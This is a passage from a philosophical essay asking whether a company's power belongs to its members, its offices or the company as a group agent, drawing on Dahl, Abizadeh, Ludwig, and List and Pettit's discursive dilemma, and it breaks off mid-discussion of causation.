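# Whether an organization's power is only the power of its members

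## What it means to say that an organization has power

When people say "the company closed the plant," they attribute an act to an organization. Whoever closed the plant must have had the power to do so, and there are at least four candidates: the chief executive who announced the closure, the board of directors that approved it, the shareholders who own the company, and the company itself. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how to choose among them. Some hold that an organization's power is only the power of the people in it, under a collective name. Others hold that the organization has power that none of those people has, or that the power belongs to the positions they fill.

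British company law sets out fairly exactly who may take a company's decisions. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, a set of standard internal rules for companies, let the directors "exercise all the powers of the company". The directors decide by majority at a meeting, or unanimously without one. They may delegate any of their powers, for instance to a chief executive, and may take them back. The shareholders can order the directors to keep the plant open, but only by a special resolution, which needs three quarters of the votes, and an order that arrives after the closure does not undo it. The directors, the chief executive and the shareholders therefore each have some claim to the power to close the plant, and the regulations describe the powers they all draw on as the company's. But these are legal powers, meaning rights to take decisions that bind the company, and a right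 to decide does not by itself give anyone the ability to bring anything about. If the workforce occupies the plant and keeps it running, and the police decline to come, the board cannot close it despite having the legal right to do so.

### Power-to and power-over

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023) finds two long-standing ideas of power in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described power as the means to obtain some future good. This is power-to, an agent's ability to bring about an outcome. A board that can turn a car plant into a warehouse has this kind of power. Eleven years earlier, Hobbes had described power as the excess of one person's power above another's, which makes it a relation between agents. The modern term is power-over, an agent's ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, or to shape their options.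 The same board has power over its workers if it can get them to accept lower pay by threatening to close the plant.

The best-known definition of power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they were doing anyway, has no power over them, while a policeman who turns the traffic left has some. Dahl also put a number on the difference. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B in that matter is then

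M = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if the teacher threatens to fail anyone who has not read it. The teacher's power over the student's holiday reading is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98.

Dahl called power a relation among people, but his list of possible actors in the same paper includes individuals, groups, roles, offices, governments and nation-states. His formula therefore measures A's power only after someone has decided who or what A is, and it doesn't help with that decision. One of Dahl's examples shows how easily an observer can choose the wrong actor. The president of the XYZ Corporation announces each new policy, and the top officials comply at once. An observer who investigates finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand.

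Abizadeh rejects the idea that all social power is power over others, because people often bring things about with help and not only against opposition. On his account, an agent V has social power within a given social structure when V can bring about an outcome O with the assistance of agents X, despite the resistance of agents Y. Either X or Y may be empty. In the case of the plant, V might be the board and O the closure. X would then be the managers, lawyers and security guards who carry it out, and Y the union that fights it.

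The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, keeps the first three places and changes the last, so that V brings about O with the assistance of X, "thereby affecting patients Y". This change removes resistance from the definition. Kolodny thinks the original wrongly counts every power an agent has as a social power, and the change corrects this. The description then includes workers who accept the closure quietly as well as workers who strike.

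When an organization acts, many people nearly always occupy the X place. An individualist will say that these people and those at V are all there is, while an opponent would put the organization itself at V. Neither version of the schema can settle the dispute, since both require only that V be an agent, and the two sides disagree about whether an organization is one.

### Power, resources and luck

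An ability can exist without being used. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), Abizadeh imagines an assassin who alone can reach a victim's hiding place. The assassin has the power to kill before firing, and would have it even without ever firing. Victorian law gave John Stuart Mill a power over his wife that he deplored but had whether or not he used it. Similarly, a board has the power to close a plant even during the years it keeps the plant open, and the workers may well act with that power in mind.

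Power is also distinct from resources such as money, votes or weapons. Dahl calls such resources the "base" of power and describes the base as inert. A president's veto, for example, changes nothing in the Senate until the president uses it or threatens to. Peter Morriss, another theorist of power, calls reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy", though Keith Dowding (2008) replies that there is no fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way. People usually judge a company's power by its revenue or market value, but a company with a lot of cash and a deadlocked board may be able to do little.

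Luck is harder to separate from power. Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* (2005) discusses Brian Barry's proposal that luck is the probability of getting what one wants without trying, while power depends on how much opposition one can overcome by trying. On this view, if Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not therefore more powerful. Dowding extended the idea to what he called systematic luck. He argued that capitalists often get what they want from governments without doing anything, because of the way society works. Lukes and Haglund object that an advantage institutions reproduce year after year is hardly luck, and that investors constrain politicians just by doing their normal business.

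The objection seems sound, but there must still be some line between having power and merely benefiting. Abizadeh draws it by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the beneficiary had wanted something different. If a neighbour happens to splash water on a parched garden, the gardener benefits, but had no power over the outcome if the neighbour would have splashed the water whatever the gardener wanted. Likewise, a shareholder who is glad that the plant has closed had no power over the closure if the shareholder's wishes made no difference to it.

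### Organizations, members and offices

*Do organizations have causal powers?*, a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, describes an organization both as a structured group of individuals who pursue a fairly definite set of tasks and, in the abstract, as a set of rules and procedures that govern what those individuals do. The staff of a nuclear power station, for example, are technicians, inspectors and supervisors with particular skills who work under written procedures for maintenance and malfunction. The organization rewards them for doing the job and checks whether they have done it, and an executive can revise the rules. Much of the disagreement about organizations comes from emphasizing one of these descriptions and neglecting the other.

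A member is a person whom the organization's rules allow to take part in its decisions or its work. Directors, clerks, priests, civil servants and voting shareholders are all members in this sense. An office is a position that the rules define, with its own rights and duties, which one person can leave and another can take up. Under the model articles, a director loses the position as soon as a court makes a bankruptcy order against them, and the shareholders or the remaining directors may appoint someone else. Offices and institutions also continue to exist when the people in them are inactive. *What Are Institutions* (Hodgson 2006) gives the example of the British monarchy, which still exists while the royal family is asleep.

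Lukes and Haglund call the power that comes from such rules "institutional" and contrast it with the "brute" power of personality, physical strength or skill in bargaining. A judge who sentences a defendant relies on institutional power, and the judge's personal wishes are, or ought to be, irrelevant. The same judge may also have brute power, for example from a frightening personality.

### Supervenience, translation and explanation

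Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a company does nothing unless some people do something. This does not show that the company's power is just the power of those people, because the first claim could be true even if two stronger claims often made alongside it were false.

The modest claim, called supervenience, is that facts about organizations cannot differ unless facts about people differ too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs or their relations to one another. Brian Epstein argues in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* that the claim is false unless one weakens it so much that it adds nothing to physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical facts. But he also reports that almost everyone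 else accepts the supervenience claim.

Translation is the claim that sentences about individuals can express the full meaning of any sentence about an organization. The third claim is that facts about individuals and their interactions explain everything that organizations do. This is the core of methodological individualism, the doctrine that we should explain social facts in this way.

Supervenience can hold while translation fails, as in the case of a small board. Suppose seven directors each vote yes or no on a closure, and the majority decides. Their votes settle whether the board has approved the closure, so the board's decision supervenes on the votes. But 64 of the 128 possible patterns of votes yield approval. "The board approved the closure" is true under all 64, so it cannot mean the same as any one of them.

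An individualist might join all 64 with "or". That works for a board of seven under a fixed rule, but it is less promising for a word like "church", since people may be able to make up a church in endless ways. Even for the board, the long sentence would still contain the social terms "director" and "vote". Maurice Mandelbaum raised this difficulty in 1955 with the example of a bank teller. One can't say what a teller is without mentioning a bank, or what a bank is without using "contract" and "legal tender", and the definitions of those contain further social terms.

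A separate problem is that a full account of what an organization's members thought can fail to explain fully what the organization did. Suppose six of the seven directors vote to close a plant because it is losing money. We could learn how the closure came about from a full account of what those six people thought, but not that the plant would probably have closed with six other people in their seats, given the same losses and the same lenders. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit make the same point about crime. When unemployment rises and crime follows, one can name the individuals who lost their jobs and turned to theft, but this leaves out that others would have done so if they had not. List and Spiekermann develop this argument further in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science* (2013).

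Many individualists count being a director as a property of the person who is one, so the word "director" poses no problem for their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that individualists and their opponents often talk past each other for this reason. But a power that belongs to a person may still be one that the person would not have without the organization. The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass places a government's power to introduce a tax in the government as a whole, and a boss's power to fire people in the boss. He regards both as social powers, because even the boss's power depends on standing in certain relations to other people.

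Nor does all this show that organizations hold power. A rise in unemployment may explain a rise in crime better than any list of individuals does, but we don't think of unemployment as powerful in the way a minister is. Understanding Society credits organizations with causal powers on similar grounds. For example, if one system of tax collection brings in three quarters of what it aims at and another only half, the state that relies on the second will be short of money. This effect comes from how people and rules fit together, and Abizadeh distinguishes such structural effects from the power of agents. Steven Lukes, in *Nobody to shoot*, likewise ties power to actors, "individual or collective", whom others can reasonably hold responsible. To say that the company had the power to close the plant, one must therefore show either that the company is the right sort of agent or that something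 other than an agent can have power.

### Three views of who holds the power

The holder of a power is the person or thing that can correctly be said to have it, as opposed to a tool or channel through which someone else exercises power. On the individualist view, only persons hold power, and to speak of an organization's power is to describe theirs in another way. "The company closed the plant" is then shorthand for saying that directors voted to close it, executives gave the orders and shareholders let them.

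On the group-agent view, some organizations are agents that form goals and beliefs, act on them with some consistency, and hold power in their own right. On this view, when a company's directors vote to close a plant, it is the company that closes it, and the votes are how the company decides.

On the office view, power belongs to positions and rules, and people exercise it only while they hold those positions. The directors closed the plant in their role as directors, and one who had resigned the day before could not have voted.

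These views bear on whether an AI system can hold power. One objection is that only persons can hold power and an AI system is not a person. That objection fails if a company or an office can hold power without being a person. Other objections may remain. Abizadeh, for example, reserves social power for agents with intentions, and companies might have intentions while AI systems do not. If the individualists are right, any power that seems to lie with an AI system belongs either to some person or to nobody.

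## The view that only persons hold power

The individualist view of power draws on the older doctrine of methodological individualism. J.W.N. Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave that doctrine its best-known statement in the 1950s, following Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper. Watkins held that "the ultimate constituents of the social world are individual people", who act on their dispositions and their understanding of the situation. Explaining inflation by full employment gives only what he called a "half-way" explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation would derive the inflation from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals, who could be typical shopkeepers and wage-earners rather than named people.

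Watkins also argued for the doctrine on the ground that either human beings are the only "moving agents in history" or superhuman agents or factors are at work in it, with no third possibility. By the same reasoning, if a company's power does not belong to its directors, managers or owners, it must belong to some further being, and few people believe such a being exists.

Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, replied that much of this is either a truism or false. It is a truism that groups consist of people, and institutions of people plus rules and roles, but this does not imply anything about how to explain what institutions do. Ian Jarvie, a student of Popper's, had gone further than Watkins and called "army" merely the plural of "soldier". Lukes answered that we can speak of soldiers only because we can speak of armies.

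### Brain states and cheques

Lukes then asked what counts as a fact about an individual, and graded descriptions of people from the least social to the most social.

| Grade | Examples | What the description presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic make-up, brain states | Neither consciousness nor any social group |
| 2 | Aggression, gratification | Consciousness, but no social group |
| 3 | Co-operation, power, esteem | A social context, but no particular institution |
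| 4 | Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | Particular kinds of institution |

If individualists allow only the first three grades, their doctrine is implausible. The psychologist Hans Eysenck hoped to trace political attitudes to the central nervous system, but those attitudes can be identified only in social terms. The sociologist George Homans looked to the face-to-face behaviour that all human beings share, which leaves the differences between institutions unexplained. The restriction would also rule out most everyday explanations. Lukes borrows an example from Mandelbaum in which a Martian watches a bank teller mark a piece of paper. The Martian understands the scene on learning that the teller is certifying a withdrawal slip, but this explanation refers to a bank.

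If individualists also allow the fourth grade, Lukes finds the doctrine harmless but pointless. A historian may then write about bank tellers but not about banks, a restriction Lukes calls "a futile linguistic purism". The meaning of "bank teller" still includes the institution, which has only been "swept under the carpet".

Lukes put power in the third grade because some positions count as positions of power only in a social context. But the powers in dispute here, such as the power to close a plant or to veto a bill, belong in the fourth. No description of a chief executive's brain, temper or standing among friends would show that the executive can close a plant.

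This does not refute the view that only persons hold power, because Lukes was criticizing a doctrine about explanation. An individualist about power can consistently accept the fourth grade. The power to close the plant may belong to the executive alone even though it presupposes a company, just as Elder-Vass places the power to fire people in the boss. This claim is substantive, since defenders of the group-agent view deny it. But an individualist who makes it should be able to say what "executive" and "company" mean without referring to a further agent.

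Lukes has since softened the criticism. In *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, a published discussion with Bulle and Di Iorio, he agrees that Max Weber and Carl Menger, two founders of the individualist tradition, were never purists about vocabulary. He also finds it much more defensible to ask only that claims about large-scale phenomena come with an account of the mechanisms among individuals. He still objects that Hayek and Popper largely missed how social structures influence people. Moral norms, for example, exist within individuals and act on them, although each person experiences them as external.

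### Ludwig's account of institutional action

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher at Indiana University, has tried to explain institutional terms through what individuals do and intend, in the book *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) and in several papers. Ludwig starts from sentences such as "They moved the bench." If they moved it together, each of them, and nobody else, contributed to a single event. This does not require a group agent in addition to the people. When they move it intentionally, each of them intends to contribute under a common plan.

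Institutions also need rules and roles, which Ludwig (2025) explains with chess in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*. The rules of chess settle how a pawn moves, but not which objects are pawns. Two people on a train can play with bottle caps, as long as both treat the same caps as the same pieces. Ludwig calls this coordination *collective acceptance*. A ten-dollar bill works as money only because buyers and sellers accept it as a ten-dollar bill, unlike a hammer, which can drive in nails whatever anyone thinks of it.

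A *status role* is a socially accepted position, such as judge, clerk or private soldier, whose function a person carries out through their own intentional action. A banknote also has a function, but it needs no intentions to fulfil it. People usually enter and leave status roles by a formal step, such as signing a contract or resigning. Ludwig calls the roles "sticky" because an employee who signed insincerely, or who has lost all interest in the job, still holds it as long as the others accept that they do.

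The last element is *proxy agency*, in which one person's act counts as the act of another person or of a group. If a homeowner gives a lawyer power of attorney to sell the house, the owner sells it when the lawyer signs the papers. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, requires that a group authorize its proxy and that the other parties to the transaction recognize the arrangement. A group can let its proxy make decisions and appoint further proxies, so authority in a large organization passes along a chain.

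### "The company laid off 10,000 workers"

One of Ludwig's examples is a company that announces a layoff through its spokesperson, and his account can be extended to the steps behind the announcement. The spokesperson's words count as the company's announcement because managers authorized them and the journalists in the room know what a spokesperson is. Before that, personnel managers signed 10,000 letters. Each letter ends a job because the worker, the payroll office and the courts accept that a letter with this signature does so. The personnel managers acted on the authority of the chief executive, who had decided on the number. The board had appointed the chief executive, and the shareholders had elected the board. Those who bought their shares later accepted the arrangement by joining it, much as one can accept a contract without reading the small print. It is therefore true that the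 company announced a layoff, although only persons acted at each step.

However, they did not all intend the same thing. When a club lets its president hire staff and the president hires John Smith, the club has hired Smith, but the members intended only that the club have staff. Similarly, the shareholders may have intended only that managers run the business at a profit. The chief executive intended to cut 10,000 jobs, and a manager at one plant intended to dismiss a particular welder.

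It is less clear who "the company" is. Ludwig holds that "the corporation is strictly speaking its shareholders", and that the managers and employees form a second organization, which acts as the shareholders' proxy. He regards the corporation's separate legal identity as a useful pretence, which protects the shareholders from the company's creditors and the company's assets from the shareholders. Michael Bratman, in a review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, finds it odd that, on this view, talk about what a corporation does is not directly about managers who own no shares.

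The theory is also difficult to use for finding out who has power. Ludwig holds that every member of a group is an agent, however indirectly, of what its proxies do in its name. A retired teacher with twenty shares, who first learned of the layoff from a newspaper, is therefore an agent of the layoff. But by Abizadeh's test the teacher had no power over it, since the teacher's wishes made no difference. To find out who had power, one has to ask at each link who could have changed the outcome. The chief executive could perhaps have halved the number of people laid off, while the plant manager could only have chosen someone else instead of the welder.

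Bratman also doubts that everyone in an institution accepts its rules in the way Ludwig requires. A judge might do the job only for the salary and not care whether the legal system works. On Ludwig's definitions, this judge is not a member of the state. Ludwig doubts that such cases exist, since people who take government posts have accepted their roles. Bratman proposes that it is enough for the judge to respond to incentives or authority set up by other people who do intend the system to work. This change seems sensible, and it adds no agents other than persons.

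Bratman also raises a more serious problem for individualism about power. Ludwig concludes from the analysis that there are no institutional agents. But philosophers also analyse individual action in terms of the person's beliefs, intentions and movements, and they don't usually conclude that individuals never act. The account of the layoff could likewise be an account of what it is for a company to act. To rule this out, Ludwig needs a separate argument. He argues that an agent must have a rich web of attitudes, and that the mind of a committee "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". So even a completely successful analysis of the layoff would not show that only persons hold power. That conclusion depends on the argument about minds, which defenders of group agents reject.

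### A court that outlives its justices

Organizations commonly outlive their members, which seems to be a problem for the individualist view. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was constitutional, and in 1954 it ruled that segregation in public schools was not. None of the 1896 justices was alive in 1954, yet people say that the Court changed its position, as though it had been one agent throughout. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), also by Ludwig, describes the same thought about corporations, that their agency seems independent of the "successive waves of people" who fill their roles.

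Ludwig answers that people are members of a group at particular times. On this account, the Supreme Court is the group of everyone who is ever a member, and what it does at a given time is what its members at that time do. "The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation is constitutional" means that the people who were members in 1896, and only they, brought about that ruling. Like "the President of the United States", the phrase "the Supreme Court" refers to different people at different times and could have referred to others. The justices of 1954 therefore rejected what the justices of 1896 had held, and no entity separate from the justices changed its mind.

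In another review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Seumas Miller (2021) calls this answer "highly plausible and somewhat novel". Miller thinks it rescues the common-sense idea of an institution as a structure of roles with people in them.

The answer deals with the problem of survival, but the 1896 case shows why "the members" is too coarse for questions of power. Seven justices upheld segregation, John Marshall Harlan dissented, and David Brewer took no part. Ludwig holds that people who vote against a decision still contribute to it, just as people pushing back against a boulder contribute to how it moves. He also allows that, for most purposes, one could say that only some "operative" members act when an institution does. This second way of speaking is better for questions of power, since the majority could settle the case and Harlan could not.

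Miller raises two objections of his own. Suppose thousands of people carry a baton around the world, each walking a kilometre before passing it on. The relay takes years, and many of the later walkers had never heard of it when the early ones set out. They cannot have intended the early walkers' contributions, so participants in a joint action should not have to intend what the others do. Miller would require only that each walker intentionally walks one stretch, believes that the others have walked or will walk theirs, and aims to have the whole relay completed. This is a problem for Ludwig's definition, but Miller's replacement is just as individualist.

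The other objection concerns rights and duties. A police officer's power to arrest people is partly a right to do so, and on Ludwig's account that right comes from how the institution's participants intend to deal with one another. Miller finds it mysterious that intentions alone should create rights, and holds that such rights derive partly from the goods an institution provides, such as law and order. If Ludwig relies on a tacit agreement instead, Miller suspects the account is circular, because agreements and promises are themselves institutions. This is close to Lukes's complaint about the carpet. Ludwig could reply that the chess players on the train coordinate on their bottle caps without promising anything. That seems right about the caps, but it is a less convincing explanation of why anyone has a duty to obey a police officer.

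### Contracts, resources and incentives

Economists reached a similar view without drawing on the philosophy of action. In *Theory of the Firm*, Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) argued that most organizations are simply legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or connecting point, for contracts among individuals. They compared the firm to the wheat market, which produces a price although nobody thinks it has intentions, and thought it equally wrong to treat a firm as a person with motives. In their view, what a firm does results from many people pursuing their own aims under their contracts, so one explains it by looking at what each of them stands to gain or lose. For example, a manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost of a company jet, while one who owns a tenth of the shares bears only a tenth of it.

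On this theory, the layoff is the ending of 10,000 contracts. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had already concluded in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer. The employer, like the shopper, can only stop dealing with the other party. But by Dahl's measure, which compares what someone would do with and without another's action, the two cases differ a great deal. A shopper who threatens to go elsewhere will hardly change the grocer's opening hours, whereas a manager who threatens dismissal may well get a worker to accept night shifts, because the worker has much more to lose than the grocer.

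The theory is also awkward because the company it calls a fiction is a party to the contracts. A worker's contract is with the company, and it remains in force after everyone who negotiated it has left. An individualist can follow Ludwig and treat the company's name as a legal device for arranging relations among people. But a contract is as much an institution as a cheque, so the economists' explanation also remains at Lukes's fourth grade.

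In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991) and *Power* (1996), Keith Dowding defines social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives to bring about an outcome. To find out who has it, one looks at the resources people have for doing this. Dowding lists information, legitimate authority, reputation, and conditional and unconditional incentives.

Suppose an executive wants a union to accept lower pay. The executive can show the union's leaders accounts they have not seen, or order a staffing review that managers will carry out because of the executive's position. The executive can also threaten to close the plant unless the union agrees. This is a conditional incentive, and it is more believable if the executive has closed a plant before. Or the executive can offer generous terms to anyone who leaves, whatever the union decides. This is an unconditional incentive,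 and it may make the workers less willing to fight.

This describes the executive's power in much more detail than "the company is powerful." It also helps to avoid inventing powerful people. Workers may fail to form a union because each of them leaves the organizing to the others. They are then weak even if nobody has acted to keep them weak, although together they could achieve what none of them could alone. Authority fits the analysis less well than the other resources, because it passes to the successor when the executive leaves the post.

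### Who is answerable

A practical advantage of individualism is that it directs attention to people who can answer for what they did. Ludwig imagines an oil company's chief executive who orders drilling beside a state park with fragile wetlands, without any assessment of the risk of a spill, and a spill follows. Ludwig agrees that the company is to blame, but treats this as only the first step in finding which individuals are. The chief executive is to blame for harm that was foreseeable. So are those who appointed the chief executive, if they should have seen that the person was unfit, and any analysts who carelessly got the risk wrong. A worker on the rig may usually rely on the people giving the orders, but not once the danger is obvious, and Ludwig denies that a concentration camp guard could use this excuse. People with more power over others in the organization also have a stricter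 duty to look out for harm.

Ludwig sets aside what he calls a responsibility gap, in which an institution causes harm, perhaps because of its structure, and no individual is culpable. There can be a similar gap in power. Suppose the oil company's geologists know of a fault in the rock and its engineers know of a weak valve. Either problem would be harmless alone, and all of them report what their jobs require. Nobody learns that the two together make a spill likely. Together, the staff have the knowledge and equipment to prevent the spill, but none of them is in a position to use it for that purpose.

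An individualist can say that the geologists and engineers had the power jointly. This is a natural description of another of Ludwig's examples, in which ten men beat someone to death and every man's blows are necessary. But those men share a plan, and the oil company's staff have no plan for combining their knowledge. If people have a joint power whenever they could bring something about by organizing themselves differently, almost any crowd is very powerful. If that isn't enough for joint power, the individualist has to say that nobody had the power to prevent the spill, even though an investigator may reasonably conclude that the company could have prevented it.

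## The view that organizations are agents with power of their own

If an investigator concludes that an oil company could have prevented a spill but that no one in it could have, the investigator is attributing a power to the company itself. Individualists have to reject or reinterpret this conclusion. Defenders of the group-agent view think it may be literally true, because a company can have aims and beliefs that differ from those of its staff, and can act on them.

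### French's internal decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French gave an influential early defence of this view in 1979. French argued that a corporation has an *internal decision structure* with two parts. One is a chart of responsibilities that sets out the corporation's positions and their levels of authority. The other is a set of rules, usually part of company policy, for recognizing which decisions count as the corporation's own.

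French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. They have many reports to consider, including financial forecasts and legal opinions. Several departments have worked on these reports, removing much of what any one author personally wanted. Because the company's rules authorize the executives to settle the matter by vote, one can also describe their vote as Gulf Oil's decision. The company's reasons can differ from theirs. One executive might vote yes in the hope of a promotion, and another just to end the meeting. If joining the cartel carries out an established company policy, French would still hold that Gulf Oil joined for the reasons behind that policy.

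Ludwig could accept most of this, since Ludwig's account also relies on roles, authorizations and accepted rules. French's example shows that the company's reasons can differ from those of the executives who voted. But a reason written into a policy might be one that some earlier executives had. A stronger case would need an account of what an agent is, and an example in which a company reaches a conclusion that nobody in it holds.

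### What makes something an agent

In *Group agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that there really are group agents "over and above the individual agents who compose them". On their account, an agent must have beliefs, or at least representations of how things are, and goals. It must be able to act on its goals in light of those representations, and do this consistently enough for its beliefs and goals to guide what it does.

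Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the conditions with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. The robot scans the table, detects which objects are on their sides, and adjusts its movements to their size and distance. It is an agent because in normal circumstances it reliably pursues its goal across many situations, even though it may misjudge an object's position in bad light or knock a glass off the edge. A sunflower that turns to follow the sun is not an agent, because it adjusts only to changes in the sun's angle.

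Some groups of people fail the test too. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing in how they are organized determines what the group would have done if there had been a life raft or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for making plans, which usually determine what it would do if demand fell or a supplier failed. These procedures, which Pettit compares to French's decision structure, must keep working when the staff changes.

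The test also distinguishes a company from the wheat market, to which Jensen and Meckling compared it. A company that cannot borrow from one bank will try another. The price of wheat responds to every harvest, but the market does not pursue any outcome by a second route when the first fails.

This is a low standard for agency. Ludwig denies that committees are agents because their minds would be nearly empty, whereas Pettit counts something as an agent even if it has only one goal. They disagree partly about how to use the word "agent". Pettit's standard seems more useful for questions about power. A union negotiating with a company needs to know the company's goals and how it will respond to a strike, and it matters little whether the company also has a rich mental life. But anyone who adopts this standard must also accept that simple robots are agents, and perhaps that AI systems are too,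 as List has since argued.

### Three directors and a plant

Suppose three directors run a company that closes a plant if and only if the plant will go on losing money (p) and nobody will buy it (q). Director A believes both. Director B believes the plant will go on losing money but expects to find a buyer. Director C doubts that anyone will buy the plant but expects it to recover.

| | p: the plant will go on losing money | q: nobody will buy it | p and q |
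|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company adopts the majority's view on every question, it will believe that the plant will go on losing money, that nobody will buy it, and that these two things are not both true. The company's beliefs will be inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. List and Pettit call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. It first came up in legal theory, where a panel of judges can face it when a verdict depends on more than one finding. The company cannot act on these beliefs, since its own policy would require the managers to both close the plant and keep it open.

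The company can answer all three questions consistently in four ways. If it accepts both p and q, it must accept "p and q", which B and C reject. If it accepts only p, it goes against A and C, who accept q. If it accepts only q, it goes against A and B, who accept p. If it accepts neither, it goes against the majority on both p and q. A company that answers all three questions consistently must therefore hold at least one view that most of its directors reject.

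Changing the number of votes required would not help if the same number applied to every statement, including denials. List and Pettit proved a general result of this kind in 2002, which the three directors can illustrate. Suppose the company gives every director equal weight, decides each question only by the votes on that question, and uses the same threshold for every statement. Two directors accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both", so the company must treat these three statements alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because it believes that the plant will recover and a buyer will turn up, but also that the plant will go on losing money and nobody will buy it. To avoid both contradictions, the company has to give the directors unequal weight, set different thresholds for different statements, let its answers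 to some questions follow from its answers to others, or leave some questions open.

Companies can choose differently among these options. Two companies could have the same three directors and identical plants. In the first, the directors vote on p and on q, and the results determine whether the plant closes. It closes, although only A thinks the conditions for closing are met. In the second, the directors vote only on whether to close the plant, and it stays open. The same people, with the same opinions, have made opposite decisions because the rules were different.

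The second company stays consistent only because it has no view on p or q. If a lender asks whether the plant will go on losing money and whether anyone might buy it, the directors will have to vote on those questions too, and the dilemma returns. List and Pettit also discuss using straw polls so that members can notice a contradiction in advance and decide which view to give up.

With three conditions, a company can even reach a conclusion that none of its directors accepts. French's argument lacked an example of this kind. To construct one, let the third condition, r, be that closing the plant would not delay any orders. Suppose A accepts only p and q, B accepts only p and r, and C accepts only q and r. Each condition gets two votes, so a company that votes on the conditions closes the plant. Yet no director accepts that conclusion, because each believes that one of the conditions is false.

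None of this conflicts with supervenience. The directors' opinions and the rules together fully determine what the company concludes, but their opinions about closing do not determine it by themselves. If B and C each came to reject both conditions, p and q, the directors would still be two to one against closing, but the first company would now keep its plant open.

### From a judgement to a power

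A company does not gain power just by reaching a conclusion. A debating society's conclusions, for example, usually have no effect. The argument that the first company has power over the closure requires two premises. One is that the company reaches its own judgement about closing through a procedure whose result may differ from what most of the directors think. The other is that the managers and staff act on that judgement, whatever it is. If both are true, the company's judgement controls whether the plant closes, and the company passes Abizadeh's test because the outcome would have been different if it had decided differently.

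The second premise links the company's judgement to its power. It requires both that the managers would close the plant if the company concluded they should and that they would keep it open if the company concluded otherwise. If they would have closed it whatever the company concluded, the company had no more power over the closure than Dahl's bystander had over drivers who were keeping to the right anyway.

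Pettit supports this premise with the idea that members *acquiesce* in the group's requirements. They play their own parts and accept that others have the right to play theirs. Members do this intentionally, at least in the weak sense that they foresee that following instructions will help the group do what it does, whereas ants act together for their colony more or less mechanically. Members can also acquiesce unwillingly, as when a worker takes a job because the alternative is starvation.

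Individualists may object that if the company has power only while people go along with it, the power is really theirs. But every ruler's power depends on cooperation. A general whose soldiers have all deserted has no power, but we don't conclude that the soldiers held the general's power while they obeyed. Abizadeh's definition allows an agent's power to depend on the assistance of others. One manager who refuses to close the plant will probably change little, since the company can give the job to someone else. If all the managers and workers refused together, they could stop the closure, as in the case of the occupied plant, but they would then have taken the power away from the company, which is different from having held it all along.

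The comparison is imperfect, because a general is clearly distinct from the soldiers, while it is disputed whether a company is distinct from its members. So the comparison helps only if the first premise is true and the company has a judgement of its own.

The first premise is more plausible for some companies than for others, depending on how they work. Pettit distinguishes groups that follow an authorized spokesperson from groups that construct a common voice through their procedures. If a founder decides everything and the staff go along, the company may still count as an agent, but its judgements are the founder's, and it seems more accurate to say that the founder has the power. The group-agent view is much stronger for a company whose rules can produce a conclusion that every director rejects, because unless the directors vote strategically, none of them gets the result that their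 own judgement supports.

This also gives Pettit an answer to Watkins, who thought that anyone who denied that people alone move history must believe that something superhuman moves it too. The philosopher Leo Townsend explains that Pettit rejects "animation theory", the idea, which Pettit traces to Hegel, that a transcendent force turns a group into a single centre of agency. No such force is involved when three directors vote on p and q. But Townsend asks who makes these group agents, which Pettit describes as "made, not born", and doubts that Pettit has shown how they can be more than a manner of speaking without being mysterious.

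Shareholders who chose to have the directors vote on p and q separately have influenced which plants close. But their influence is limited, since they may have chosen the rule years before anyone had an opinion about this plant. To have had power over its closure, they would have needed some way to change the result.

### A policy that outlasts its staff

A second argument for the group-agent view, which does not depend on voting, comes from List and Spiekermann's *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do. But they hold that when a social regularity would survive changes in the individuals who realize it, one should explain it by the higher-level fact.

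Suppose an insurer has refused since 1998 to pay any claim that arrives more than ninety days after an accident. Everyone who wrote this policy has retired, and the claims department has replaced its whole staff more than once. A clerk now refuses a claim that arrived on day ninety-five. One could say that the policy caused the refusal, or that the exact mixture of knowledge, habit and concern for the job in the clerk's mind did.

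On one common account, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. C makes a difference to E when two things are true:

1. If C were present, E would occur.
2. If C were absent, E would not occur.

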